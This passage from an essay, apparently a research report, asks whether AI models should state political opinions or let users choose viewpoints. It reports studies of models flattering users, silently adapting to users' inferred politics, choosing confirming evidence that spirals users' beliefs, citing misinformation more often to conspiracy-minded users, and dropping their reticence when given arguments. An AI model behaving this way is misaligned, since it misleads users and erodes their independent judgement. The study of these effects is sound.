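In more recent tests, the strongest models were fairly consistent. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, asked 43 models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, about American policies and then varied the instructions. Among the 33 models that answered most of the questions under every wording, agreement with the original answers averaged about 0.7 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When told to answer as a language model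 instead of as a voter, several models refused, but agreement among the rest was still above 0.6.

The language of a question affects some models' answers much more than others'. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reports how eight models answered questions from Swiss popular votes in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the questions and Claude on 93.8%, but Mistral's model did so on only 50%. Mistral's model answered yes 17% of the time in German and 82% in Romansh, although it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions.

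International disputes are harder still. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) translated questions about seven disputes into the languages of the countries involved, such as Greek and Turkish for the Aegean islands. In 36.7% of cases, the models took opposite sides in the two languages. One likely reason is that Turkish texts support the Turkish claim more often than Greek texts do.

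Smaller differences between languages may be due more to the test than to the model. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reworded a political questionnaire and found that differences between languages persisted, but their size and sometimes their direction changed. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that changing the language shifted models' positions on a political map, but seldom far enough to confuse, say, a left-wing libertarian character with a right-wing authoritarian one.

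On settled questions, models' answers also change little with the user's views. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) scored answers about climate change from 0 to 10, where 10 matches the scientific consensus. When users revealed nothing about themselves, every system scored at least 9.6, though Gemma did not always take a position. For four systems, scores differed by less than 0.2 between users who described themselves as strongly sceptical and those who described themselves as strongly convinced. Every system condemned Nazism, whether the user seemed neutral or sympathetic to it.

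### Reasonable disagreement or noise?

Two models that disagree about sanctuary cities may have different but equally reasonable standards, as permissivists say people can. Or the disagreement may be noise, with their answers varying for reasons unrelated to the question.

To tell whether two models disagree or their answers just vary from one reply to the next, a researcher can first ask each model the same question many times. Suppose one model says yes in 60% of its replies and the other in 40%. One reply from each will conflict 52% of the time, but two replies from the same model will conflict 48% of the time, which is nearly as often. If the figures were 98% and 2%, replies from different models would conflict 96% of the time and replies from the same model only 4%.

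Reber and colleagues found a lot of this internal disagreement in their basketball forecasts. One small model forecast each game nine times, using scouting reports written in advance. Its nine forecasts disagreed about the winner in 29 of the 59 games. The forecasts used different combinations of reports, which may explain part of the disagreement, but nobody would say the model had several sets of standards.

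Real standards should also affect more than one answer. An economist who values simplicity will favour simple explanations of trade and inflation as well as of wages. If a model's answers appear to favour simplicity on the minimum wage but on nothing else, the model probably has no such standard.

Another test is to give both models the same series of new studies. Ben and Clara differ only in their priors, so the ratio between their odds stays the same whatever they both read. If the ratio between the models' odds also stayed roughly the same, their disagreement would look like a difference in priors, but if the ratio varied erratically, it would look like noise.

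A model could pass all of these tests and still have unreasonable standards, just as a conspiracy theorist can be consistent. Someone also has to judge whether the standards are defensible.

The origin of models' leanings gives some reason to doubt them. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. The models were mostly near the political centre before this training, but afterwards all three gave answers close to those of strong Democrats. If human raters' preferences caused the shift, it was not a response to new evidence about policy. The models resemble the student in Roger White's example, whose opinion depended on whether she went to MIT or Berkeley. A permissivist can reply that standards from an arbitrary source may still be reasonable, but the model then needs some other reason to trust them.

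### Reasons to state a view

A model that keeps a stable leaning to itself is withholding something a user might want to take into account, though it isn't lying. If the user sincerely asks what the model thinks, a frank answer is more honest than a long reply that avoids the question.

Opinions can also be useful. A county official deciding whether to open a retraining scheme has to weigh the evidence on job losses. An adviser who only lists considerations leaves the official to do this alone, without an explained judgement to compare with their own.

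One argument for models saying what they think is that they influence people anyway, so it is better if they do it openly. Aldahoul and colleagues took 883 political questions that people had asked ChatGPT and put them to five other models. Three more models then judged whether each reply was liberal, conservative or neutral. All five gave more liberal replies than conservative ones, by margins ranging from 7 percentage points for Grok 4.1 Fast to 23.5 for Mistral Large 3. The judges often disagreed, so the exact figures are doubtful.

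*Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, 2026) found that five models used persuasive techniques in virtually every conversation, even when users only wanted information or advice. The models mainly appealed to logic and figures, so much of what the paper counts as persuasion is ordinary explanation. Still, a model that leans one way may choose figures that favor that side. If it stated its opinion, users would know what slant to watch for, just as newspaper readers can allow for slant more easily in an editorial than in the choice of news.

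### Do models change people's minds?

The argument about openness is only as strong as the evidence that unstated leanings affect people. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment, studied 935 registered voters before the American presidential election. 695 of them discussed Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's policies with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4, and the other 240 just wrote down their own thoughts.

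The models favoured Biden in conversation, although the researchers hadn't asked them to persuade anyone. Participants divided 100 points between the candidates before and after the conversation, and Biden's average rose from 50.8 to 52.4. Compared with the control group, the effect was between 1.5 and 2.3 points, depending on the model. When the researchers counted each participant as a vote for whichever candidate they leaned towards, Biden's lead grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The researchers didn't check whether the change lasted.

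In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4. Most discussed policies for about ten minutes, while a control group talked about travel. Of those who discussed US politics, 44% said the conversation had changed their views. Their ratings of policies moved by an average of 0.94 points on a 0-to-10 scale, though people's ratings vary somewhat even without a conversation.

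Hewitt and colleagues compared these changes with the results of deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts. On average, the models tended to move people's opinions in the same direction as the polls had. That is mildly reassuring, since the polls try to make people better informed without favouring a side. Unlike the polls, however, the conversations with models did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. The six models had very similar effects, despite their different reputations.

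Aldahoul and colleagues tested whether models move people towards the models' own leanings. They asked 1,523 Americans about gun control, immigration, policing and taxes, often after a three-minute conversation with a model. For each topic, they chose models with unusually liberal or conservative positions. Models that weren't told to argue had no detectable effect (an estimated −0.2 percentage points). Models told to argue for a side moved people 10.6 points more than those did. A model told to present both sides changed people's opinions no more than having no conversation did.

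The result for models without instructions is good evidence against large hidden effects. It doesn't rule out small ones, because by a rough conversion the true effect could be as high as 1.4 points. The result is also compatible with the changes Hewitt and colleagues found. People can change their minds during a conversation without moving towards what the model would have chosen, and they have more time to change their minds in ten minutes than in three.

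Models have much larger effects when someone tells them to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports on British experiments in which nearly 77,000 people discussed politics with chatbots. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. A Scientific American article on this research also describes other experiments, in which chatbots were less persuasive if they gave no evidence, and those arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

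*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with several kinds of human persuader across 18,978 conversations. On British policy questions, the models moved people's agreement by 12.9 points, 4.6 more than elite debaters who had spent hours preparing. After 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, it still led them by 4.1 points in a second experiment. The models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they provide. When the researchers limited the models to short messages at human speed, the models did no better than the debaters who had practised against them.

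The claim that models influence people anyway is only partly right. A model's leaning seems to have little effect on people in a short conversation unless the model argues for it. Arguing has a large effect, though more than half of it may fade within a month. This weakens the case for stating opinions, because a model that presents both sides may avoid most of the influence that stating its opinion is supposed to expose.

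### Reasons for reticence

The main argument for reticence, or declining to state an opinion, is scale. Suppose 50 million voters ask the same model about a referendum, and its opinion leads one in 200 of them to switch from No to Yes. Those 250,000 people shift the margin by 500,000 votes. A newspaper columnist may also reach millions of readers, but other columnists argue the opposite, whereas leading models often lean the same way.

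Autonomy is a second concern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes real conversations in which a model acted as a moral judge of people's spending, dating and careers, sometimes over more than 200 exchanges. Users repeatedly asked whether they were doing the right thing, and often adopted the model's verdicts as their own standards. Most people can hear a friend's opinion without losing the ability to form their own, so a single opinion from a model on the minimum wage is unlikely to do this harm. The danger is greater when someone asks for a verdict every day and has stopped weighing the reasons. The model can then ask what matters to them instead of giving another verdict.

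Popular models could also make opinions more uniform. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) calls this "manufactured consensus" and warns that people may not notice the influence of a tool they regard as neutral. The same risk applies when a model doesn't state its leanings, so it is a better reason for balanced answers than for withholding opinions. A model that withholds its opinion but presents facts selectively would be worse than one that states its opinion.

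Models are also doubtful authorities. They have no track record on moral questions, and their leanings may come from the preferences of the people who rated their replies. If a model supports one country's claim when asked in Turkish and the other country's when asked in Greek, neither answer gives users a reason to change their minds. This objection is weaker for models that answer consistently, and for factual questions on which researchers can check the models' forecasts.

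### Declining to answer and denying an opinion

A model that says "I have no view on assisted dying" may be saying something false if it supports legalisation in nearly every reply when it has to choose. Similarly, a doctor who votes in every election says something false if she claims to have no political opinions, but she can decline to share them by saying "I'd rather not tell you how I vote."

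Whether a model is right to deny having a view depends on what counts as having one. If only a conscious being can have a view, the denial may be true, but users are likely to take it to mean that the model has no leaning. It would be more informative for the model to say that it declines to take a side but tends to choose legalisation when forced to pick. If its choice changes with the wording of the question, it can truthfully say that it has no settled view. A model's own account of its leanings may be wrong, so companies should test the model before training it to make either claim.

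A model's claim to have no opinions also conflicts with its making assertions. Zheng and colleagues explain that people who assert something present themselves as believing it or having grounds for it, so it would be absurd to reply, "Job losses are likely, but I have no view on whether they are." A model that tells users anything about the minimum wage has therefore taken some positions, and can withhold its views only on other points.

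Reticence works only if it is consistent. When Triedman and Shmatikov gave Claude Opus 4 arguments on subjects it had refused to judge, it stopped refusing, even when the arguments were balanced. A user who pasted in one article from each side would have received a verdict that another user couldn't get by asking directly. That model is old now, but the same test would show whether a newer model's reticence is as easy to avoid.

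### Facts and values

The case for withholding an opinion is much weaker on factual questions. A model's estimate of how likely a $17 minimum wage is to reduce employment summarises evidence that most users have no time to read. Withholding it leaves them worse informed, and if the evidence is strong, as on climate change, silence also suggests that the question is open. On factual questions, "What do you think?" means roughly "What does the evidence show?", and a model should answer it.

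On a moral question such as euthanasia, a model's opinion gives users little reason to change their own, beyond the arguments the model offers. Users lose less here if the model withholds its opinion, and there is a greater risk that people will treat a fluent reply as expert judgement. Some moral questions are settled, though, and a model that declined to say whether slavery was wrong would mislead people as badly as one that declined to say whether the Earth is round.

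When a question mixes facts and values, a model should treat the two parts differently. If asked whether Congress should adopt the $17 minimum wage, it can say how likely it thinks job losses are and give its best estimate of how many workers would earn more. It can then explain how the decision depends on the weight a person gives to each, without saying how it would weigh them itself.

### Does permissivism support reticence?

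If several credences are rational, there is no special reason to treat a model's credence as the right one. Suppose the model's credence that the $17 minimum wage would cause job losses is 0.80, and Ben raises his from 0.63 after hearing this. He has replaced one rational credence with another without learning anything new about wages. A permissivist might therefore think the model should not have shared its credence.

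Stating one permitted view misleads people only if the model presents it as the only one. If the model also says that someone who has read the same studies could rationally have a credence of 0.63 or 0.90, a reader with either credence can see that they have no reason to change it. Defenders of uniqueness have as much reason for caution as permissivists do, since a model could spread a mistaken credence to millions of people.

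Permissivism makes uniform opinion look more harmful. Suppose users' credences range from 0.63 to 0.90, and each conversation moves every user a tenth of the remaining distance towards 0.80. After ten conversations, the range shrinks from 27 percentage points to about 9. If all the original credences were rational, nobody has become more rational, and people have fewer opponents to test their reasons against. In practice the effect would probably be smaller, because persuasion tends to fade. But people also return to the same chatbot, and no experiment has followed them through years of ordinary use.

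A labelled opinion reduces these drawbacks. The model says that the opinion is its own, gives its main reasons, and describes the strongest alternative and what would lead someone to accept it. The table compares a labelled opinion about the minimum wage with two other replies.

| Reply | What the user learns | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| "It would cost jobs" | Which side the model favours | The user thinks that no informed person disagrees |
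| Both sides' arguments, with no opinion | Why economists disagree | The user can't tell how strong the evidence is, or whether the model leans one way |
| "I'd say 80%, because most of the studies I trust find losses. Someone who doubts their methods could reasonably say 63%" | The model's credence, its reasons and the main alternative | The user remembers the 80% and forgets the rest |

The risk in the last row is real, because evidence makes a model more persuasive and a labelled opinion includes evidence. But if the evidence is accurate, this is how people ought to change their minds. Labels may also make people more careful. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a warning helps protect people from a model that tries to change their views. Some participants read the warning before talking to the model, and in one study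 some also learned what it was trying to achieve. A label on an opinion is milder than a warning about attempted persuasion, so it may protect people less.

On the minimum wage, a labelled credence is better than silence because it tells users how strong the model thinks the evidence is. On euthanasia, it adds much less. A model could say that it leans towards legalisation because it gives great weight to a dying person's choice, and that someone more worried about pressure on vulnerable patients could reasonably disagree. The two reasons are almost all that is useful in that reply, and the model can give both without saying which it finds stronger.

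## Should users be able to choose a model's viewpoint?

A model that doesn't give its own opinion on euthanasia can still answer from someone else's viewpoint. A Catholic user might ask what follows from the belief that nobody may intentionally end a human life, and a humanist might want an answer that starts from a dying person's right to choose. Companies already let users or developers request this. But a model can also adopt a user's viewpoint without being asked.

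### Four ways to side with a user

Suppose a restaurant owner is talking to a chatbot about the $17 minimum wage. She could ask for the strongest case against it, knowing that the reply will be one-sided. She could choose a standpoint, such as "give extra weight to job losses", and the model would tell her whenever it used that standpoint. The model might instead remember that she owns a restaurant, guess her politics and emphasise job losses without telling her. Or she might say that the rise would destroy jobs, and the model might agree because she said so, which is sycophancy.

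| | What usually produces it | Who controls it | What the user knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguing a side on request | An instruction in the conversation | The user | That the reply is one-sided |
| Answering from a declared standpoint | A saved setting, a developer's standing instructions or a separately trained model | The user, the developer or the company | Which standpoint the model is using |
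| Adapting silently | Memory of earlier chats, or clues in the user's wording | Mainly the company, through its design of the memory | Usually nothing |
| Sycophancy | Training on ratings that reward agreement | The company, often without meaning to | Usually nothing |

Using memory is often harmless. If the owner lives in Ohio, a model should remember that when she asks about wage law. *PersistBench* (2026) treats it as a fault when a question calls for a neutral, factual answer and stored information about the user's beliefs or identity changes that answer. OpenAI's 2025 rules likewise do not allow personalisation in ChatGPT to override the rule on objectivity.

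ChatGPT didn't always comply. For *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers added typical Republican or Democratic statements to ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions, then asked it eight questions on other topics. ChatGPT tailored its answers to the politics it had inferred, and its recommendations included going to church.

Silent adaptation and sycophancy can look the same, but a model prone to one may be less prone to the other. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked 13 models to comment on invented news events that contained evidence for both sides. Some prompts described the user's political group, and others included an opinion from the user. All 13 models moved towards the politics they associated with the group, even when the user had expressed no opinion. The models that moved most in response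 to a group tended to move least in response to an opinion (a rank correlation of −0.76). When a user described as a committed conservative argued for a left-leaning policy, Kimi K2.5 moved 6.9 points to the right on a scale from −10 to 10, towards the politics it associated with conservatives and away from the user's stated opinion.

This slant is also harder to see. The models that graded the replies found that 9% left out one side's case when the prompt said nothing about the user, 20% when it named the user's group, and 28% when the user gave an opinion. But Fu and colleagues had told the models writing the replies not to mention the user's group, so the experiment shows only that models can adapt silently. It doesn't show how often they do so in ordinary use.

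Newer models do this too, though less. In *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), telling Claude Haiku 5.5 that the user was liberal instead of conservative moved its answers by 0.61 points on a five-point scale. GPT-6 Luna's answers moved by 0.68 points, and those of models that anyone can download moved by 0.83 to 1.48. The user's race, gender, age and education had little effect. Even without a description of the user, wording changes such as replacing "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants" reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of comparisons for the downloadable models and 4.2% for the others.

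### The permissivist argument for choice

Permissivism gives a reason to let users choose a standpoint openly:

1. On some questions, more than one set of standards is reasonable.
2. If someone's standards are reasonable, an adviser can help them by working out what the evidence supports on those standards.
3. So on those questions, a model may reason from the user's standards instead of its own.

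The second step is the controversial one. If accuracy is what matters, as Christensen thinks, a user with reasonable standards might still do better to rely on a model whose standards are more accurate. But on the minimum wage, no model has a track record showing that its standards are more accurate than the user's, so the user's standards have an equally good claim to accuracy.

Roger White would probably compare a menu of viewpoints to his student who chooses between MIT and Berkeley by the weather. Someone who wants to believe that a minimum wage rise is harmless could pick the viewpoint that supports this. The comparison is fair if the menu lists conclusions or political parties. It is less fair if the menu lists standards, such as how much a job loss should count against a raise, because users then have to say what they care about before seeing which conclusion follows. A model still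 can't tell whether users really hold the standards they select.

### What a setting may change

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a wage rise gives 100 workers $1,000 each and costs two workers their jobs, at $30,000 each. The gains come to $100,000 and the losses to $60,000. Someone who counts every dollar equally will favour the rise. But a loss of $30,000 can ruin a person in a way that $1,000 can't rescue one, so it is reasonable to give losses more weight. The rise is worth it if

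weight on losses < 100,000 / 60,000, or about 1.67

| Weight on losses | Weighted losses | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60,000 | For the rise |
| 1.5 | $90,000 | For the rise |
| 2 | $120,000 | Against the rise |

A viewpoint setting should be able to change the weight, because someone who uses a weight of 1 and someone who uses 2 disagree about values. It should not change the model's estimates of how many workers lose their jobs or what the loss costs them.

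The rule matters because a user can't tell from the verdict which kind of change produced it. Suppose the restaurant owner gives losses a weight of 1.5, and the model raises its estimate from two lost jobs to three without telling her. Her weighted losses go from $90,000 to $135,000, so she turns against the wage rise. Raising her weight to 2.25 would have had the same effect, but she would have known that she had changed her values. Because the model changed its estimate instead, she thinks she has learned something about wages.

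Some people object to a policy on principle, however its effects are weighed. Someone who thinks the state has no business setting wages, for example, will reject the whole calculation. A model answering from that standpoint should give the objection as a separate reason and leave the estimates of the policy's effects unchanged.

### When the standpoint includes a different prior

It is harder to say what a model should do when users disagree about facts, as Ben and Clara did about job losses. If their priors of 0.3 and 0.7 were both reasonable, the permissivist argument seems to imply that each of them could have a model that reasons from their own prior.

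This difference can determine whether a user should support the policy. Suppose the wage rise in the example will eliminate either those two jobs or none, and the gains are $100,000 either way. For a user who gives losses twice the weight of gains, the expected weighted loss is about $76,000 with Ben's final credence of 0.63 that the jobs will be lost, and $108,000 with Clara's of 0.90. She should therefore favour the rise if she starts where Ben did and oppose it if she starts where Clara did, even though her values are the same.

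A model could let her choose a prior, under stricter conditions than for a weight. It should apply the same likelihood ratio of 4 whichever prior she picks, because her choice doesn't change the studies. It should also give the answer for a prior at the other end of the reasonable range. For example, it could reply, "If you start from 70%, these studies raise your probability to 90%, but someone who started from 30% would be at 63%."

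The model must also establish which evidence the user's number already includes. If Clara's 90% confidence already reflects the studies and the model treats it as her prior, it will count them twice, multiplying her odds by 4 again and reporting 97%. The setting would then make her more extreme every time she used it.

Defenders of uniqueness will deny that both priors are rational, but they can accept nearly all of this. "If you start from 70%, you should end at 90%" is arithmetic, whatever the right starting point is. They can also accept settings for value questions they are unsure about, and settings that describe a viewpoint the model doesn't endorse. But they must reject telling Clara that 90% is rational for her because she chose 70%.

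### Choosing unreasonable standards

Some users will choose standards that no permissivist would defend. In the invented example about vaccines and autism, every reasonable prior led to almost the same credence, so a setting restricted to those priors would make almost no difference. To end up at 50% after the studies, a user would need to have started with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a link, or about 99.9%.

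A model can say that. It can also explain what people who distrust vaccines believe, or write a speech in their voice for a play, without answering a parent's medical question from that standpoint. The objection is a good reason to limit which viewpoints users can choose, but somebody has to set the limits, and they will be much harder to defend on moral questions than on vaccines. If a company excludes too many viewpoints, it will be imposing its own again.

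### Would choice entrench opinions?

A user who always hears answers from their own standpoint may become more confident in it without good reason. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain how this can happen even to someone who reasons perfectly. The user states a hypothesis, and the chatbot picks evidence that supports it. The user treats this evidence as a fair sample and updates by Bayes' rule. They become more confident but learn nothing about whether the hypothesis is true, because the chatbot would have picked supporting evidence either way.

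For example, if Clara started at 0.7 and a chatbot showed her three studies that found job losses, each with an apparent likelihood ratio of 4, she would reach 0.993. If the chatbot would have found three such studies regardless of the truth, the real ratio is 1, and she should have stayed at 0.7. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) describes a similar danger, in which a chatbot picks whichever report, true or invented, most strengthens the user's current belief.

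Batista and Griffiths tested their account by asking 557 people to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. After each guess, a chatbot gave them another sequence. When the sequences were random, 29.5% of people found the rule. When the chatbot was an ordinary GPT-5.1 with no instructions about which sequences to choose, only 5.9% did, about as few as when the researchers told it to confirm people's guesses (8.4%). People nevertheless became more confident.

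This is strong evidence against letting a standpoint determine which evidence a user sees, but not against a setting that changes only a weight or a prior. With such a setting, Clara would see the same studies as Ben, and she would stay at 0.90 if she asked again.

In practice, a model that knows about its user may not keep these things separate. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models profiles of invented users, with details such as age, job and personality but no politics. Personalised replies were generally more validating and more hedged. What happened to the models' independence depended on their role:

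- When people asked for personal advice, models challenged them more. The personalised reply was the one that accepted the user's account of the problem more readily in only 27% of comparisons.
- When models judged who was at fault in a quarrel, the profile made no consistent difference to how they assigned blame.
- When models had argued for a position and the user disagreed, they became more open to the user's side. The personalised reply was the more open one in 73% of comparisons.

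Kelley and Riedl ran ten-round debates with a single model. It abandoned its position more often when the other side's arguments drew on personal experience, but not when it was given the profile alone. A conversation about the minimum wage is usually closer to a debate than to a request for personal advice, so a restaurant owner who describes her struggling business may get a more agreeable answer about employment, even though her story is evidence about only one restaurant.

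Real users' histories have similar effects. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain and Park, 2025) used two weeks of context from 38 people. A memory profile raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with users by 45%. Models reflected people's viewpoints more only when they could infer those viewpoints accurately. A model doesn't need to infer the politics of a user who states them, which is a reason to keep a declared standpoint apart from the rest of the model's memory.

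A chosen viewpoint can also make opinions less rigid. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), GPT-4.1 spoke as a supporter of one party and either agreed or disagreed with the participant about a topic. Conversations that went against participants' expectations of that party reduced polarisation. A conservative can use the same setting to hear from a thoughtful liberal or from another conservative.

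Many people may not want a model to have a viewpoint. Participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) were more likely to want to talk with an AI about tasks that had a correct answer, where a viewpoint should make little difference. People also approved of balanced answers nearly as much as answers that took their side.

### Losing a common source

If every user's chatbot gives different facts, users have no shared source for checking each other's claims. Two people who consult the same encyclopedia have one, even if they disagree about what it means.

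A model's memory of a user can already affect which sources it cites. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) asked six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, about the American midterm elections. Each question came with the same ten search results, and in most trials the model also had a one-sentence memory about the user. When the memory named a publisher the user liked, the model cited that publisher among its first three sources in 33 to 39 more answers out of every 100. A memory that the user was a Republican had about the same effect as swapping a left-leaning source for a right-leaning one in one in five answers. A memory that the user kept a houseplant on their desk had no detectable effect.

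The most troubling memory described a user who distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. When given this memory, Opus 5.5 cited an article containing misinformation or a conspiracy theory in 54% of its answers, up from 24%. The three OpenAI models never cited one. A model may cite an article in order to correct it, so the figure doesn't measure how often Opus 5.5 endorsed a false claim. But Opus 5.5 still showed such articles more often to a user who was especially likely to believe them.

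A declared setting that changes only weights would avoid most of this fragmentation. The restaurant owner and a union organiser would read the same estimates from the same studies and get different verdicts, but each could see which number accounts for the difference. They might argue more productively than if both had received a neutral summary. Settings that change priors need more care, since users may repeat the 63% or the 90% and forget where it came from.

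Choice also provides less variety than it seems to. A hundred viewpoints from one model share the same training, and probably the same errors about wages. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* suggests that chatbots' persuasive abilities could instead help expose people to several perspectives, but acknowledges that this needs more testing.

### Faithful or caricatured?

A setting is useful only if the model represents the chosen viewpoint correctly. Wu and Bodhwani stress that a change in the output isn't enough. If a user asks about car-free streets from the standpoint of people with limited mobility, the reply should reason coherently from that standpoint, not just repeat a stereotype about disabled people.

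Models respond to such instructions readily. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 12 political characters to play and asked each 70 questions. The character explained about 88% of the variation in answers on economics and 93% on social issues, while the choice of model explained less than 3%. The first two figures are high partly because the researchers picked characters from across the spectrum and required single-label answers.

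But some viewpoints were hard to produce. Models tended to combine left-wing economics with progressive social views, and right-wing economics with traditional ones, even when instructed to combine them differently. A Catholic trade unionist who wants a higher minimum wage and a ban on euthanasia might therefore get a poor answer on one of these issues. More forceful instructions don't always help, since five of the seven models gave less left-wing economic answers when told to answer as a revolutionary leftist than as a less extreme one. Bućan and colleagues think prompts can't remove such limits, so a company would have to retrain the model or alter its internal workings.

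Real people mix their opinions far more than models do when imitating them. Aldahoul and colleagues note that in most contexts, fewer than 20% of voters hold ideologically consistent views. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had four models answer surveys as people with given characteristics. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the models' answers. Larger models exaggerated such links at least as much as the smallest did.

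The problem persists in recent models. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) found that party affiliation explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in real ones, and GPT-6.1 Sol was the most extreme. In a simulation described in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026), every Democratic character called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every Republican character said the same of Democrats. That paper used the much older GPT-4o mini, but it cites recent evidence that models caricature right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones.

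These studies tested how well models imitate survey respondents, which isn't quite the same as reasoning from a standpoint a user has described. They still suggest that a button marked "conservative" would give many conservatives opinions they don't hold. More specific descriptions seem to help. When Bang and colleagues gave each character its own values and its own departures from the party line, its opinions were linked more like those of real people, without its answers becoming random. A user could supply such details directly, for example by setting how much weight the model gives to job losses.

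### Openly partisan models

A company can also train or instruct a whole model to take one side. The American purchasing rules and the Federal Trade Commission's proposal would both allow this if the company discloses it. Disclosing the slant is at least more honest than hiding it and presenting the model as neutral.

A model's advertised viewpoint may not match its answers. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reports a Washington Post test in which even models marketed as conservative, including Grok, cited left-leaning arguments more often on average. The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in response to nearly every question, while Gemini presented both sides in more than 90% of its answers. A conservative who relied on a product's marketing could trust left-leaning arguments that they would have examined more carefully elsewhere.

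Politicians worry more about slants that companies don't admit to. JD Vance, the American vice-president, warns that the people building AI will push their politics into every answer. Molloy (2026), in *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, objects that Vance seems to exempt Elon Musk, the only person Molloy thinks has been caught doing this.

Governments can steer chatbots as well. On 29 September 2026 the US government launched a chatbot on America.gov that at first contradicted President Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. It soon stopped answering some political questions, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), which led to speculation that the administration had interfered. It still debunked some of Trump's other claims, so the change may have been a general rule against discussing past elections.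 A published explanation would have told users the reason, which they otherwise had no way to find out.

Disclosure works only if it gives users enough information. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found, in an experiment with a political campaign's chatbot, that telling people they were talking to an AI barely changed how much it persuaded them. Telling them what the chatbot was trying to achieve, and how, reduced its effect by 6.8 points. The estimated effect was in the same direction on all 60 policy issues.

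Labelling a model's viewpoint can make users less likely to believe it when it is right. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that short messages implying that ChatGPT favoured the party opposed to the user's made it 28% less effective at correcting mistaken beliefs, even though the researchers had told it to stay truthful. A user who reads "this model is progressive" may dismiss its employment figures along with its values. A label such as "this answer counts job losses 1.5 times as heavily as gains" gives them less reason to doubt the figures, though the study did not test labels of that kind.
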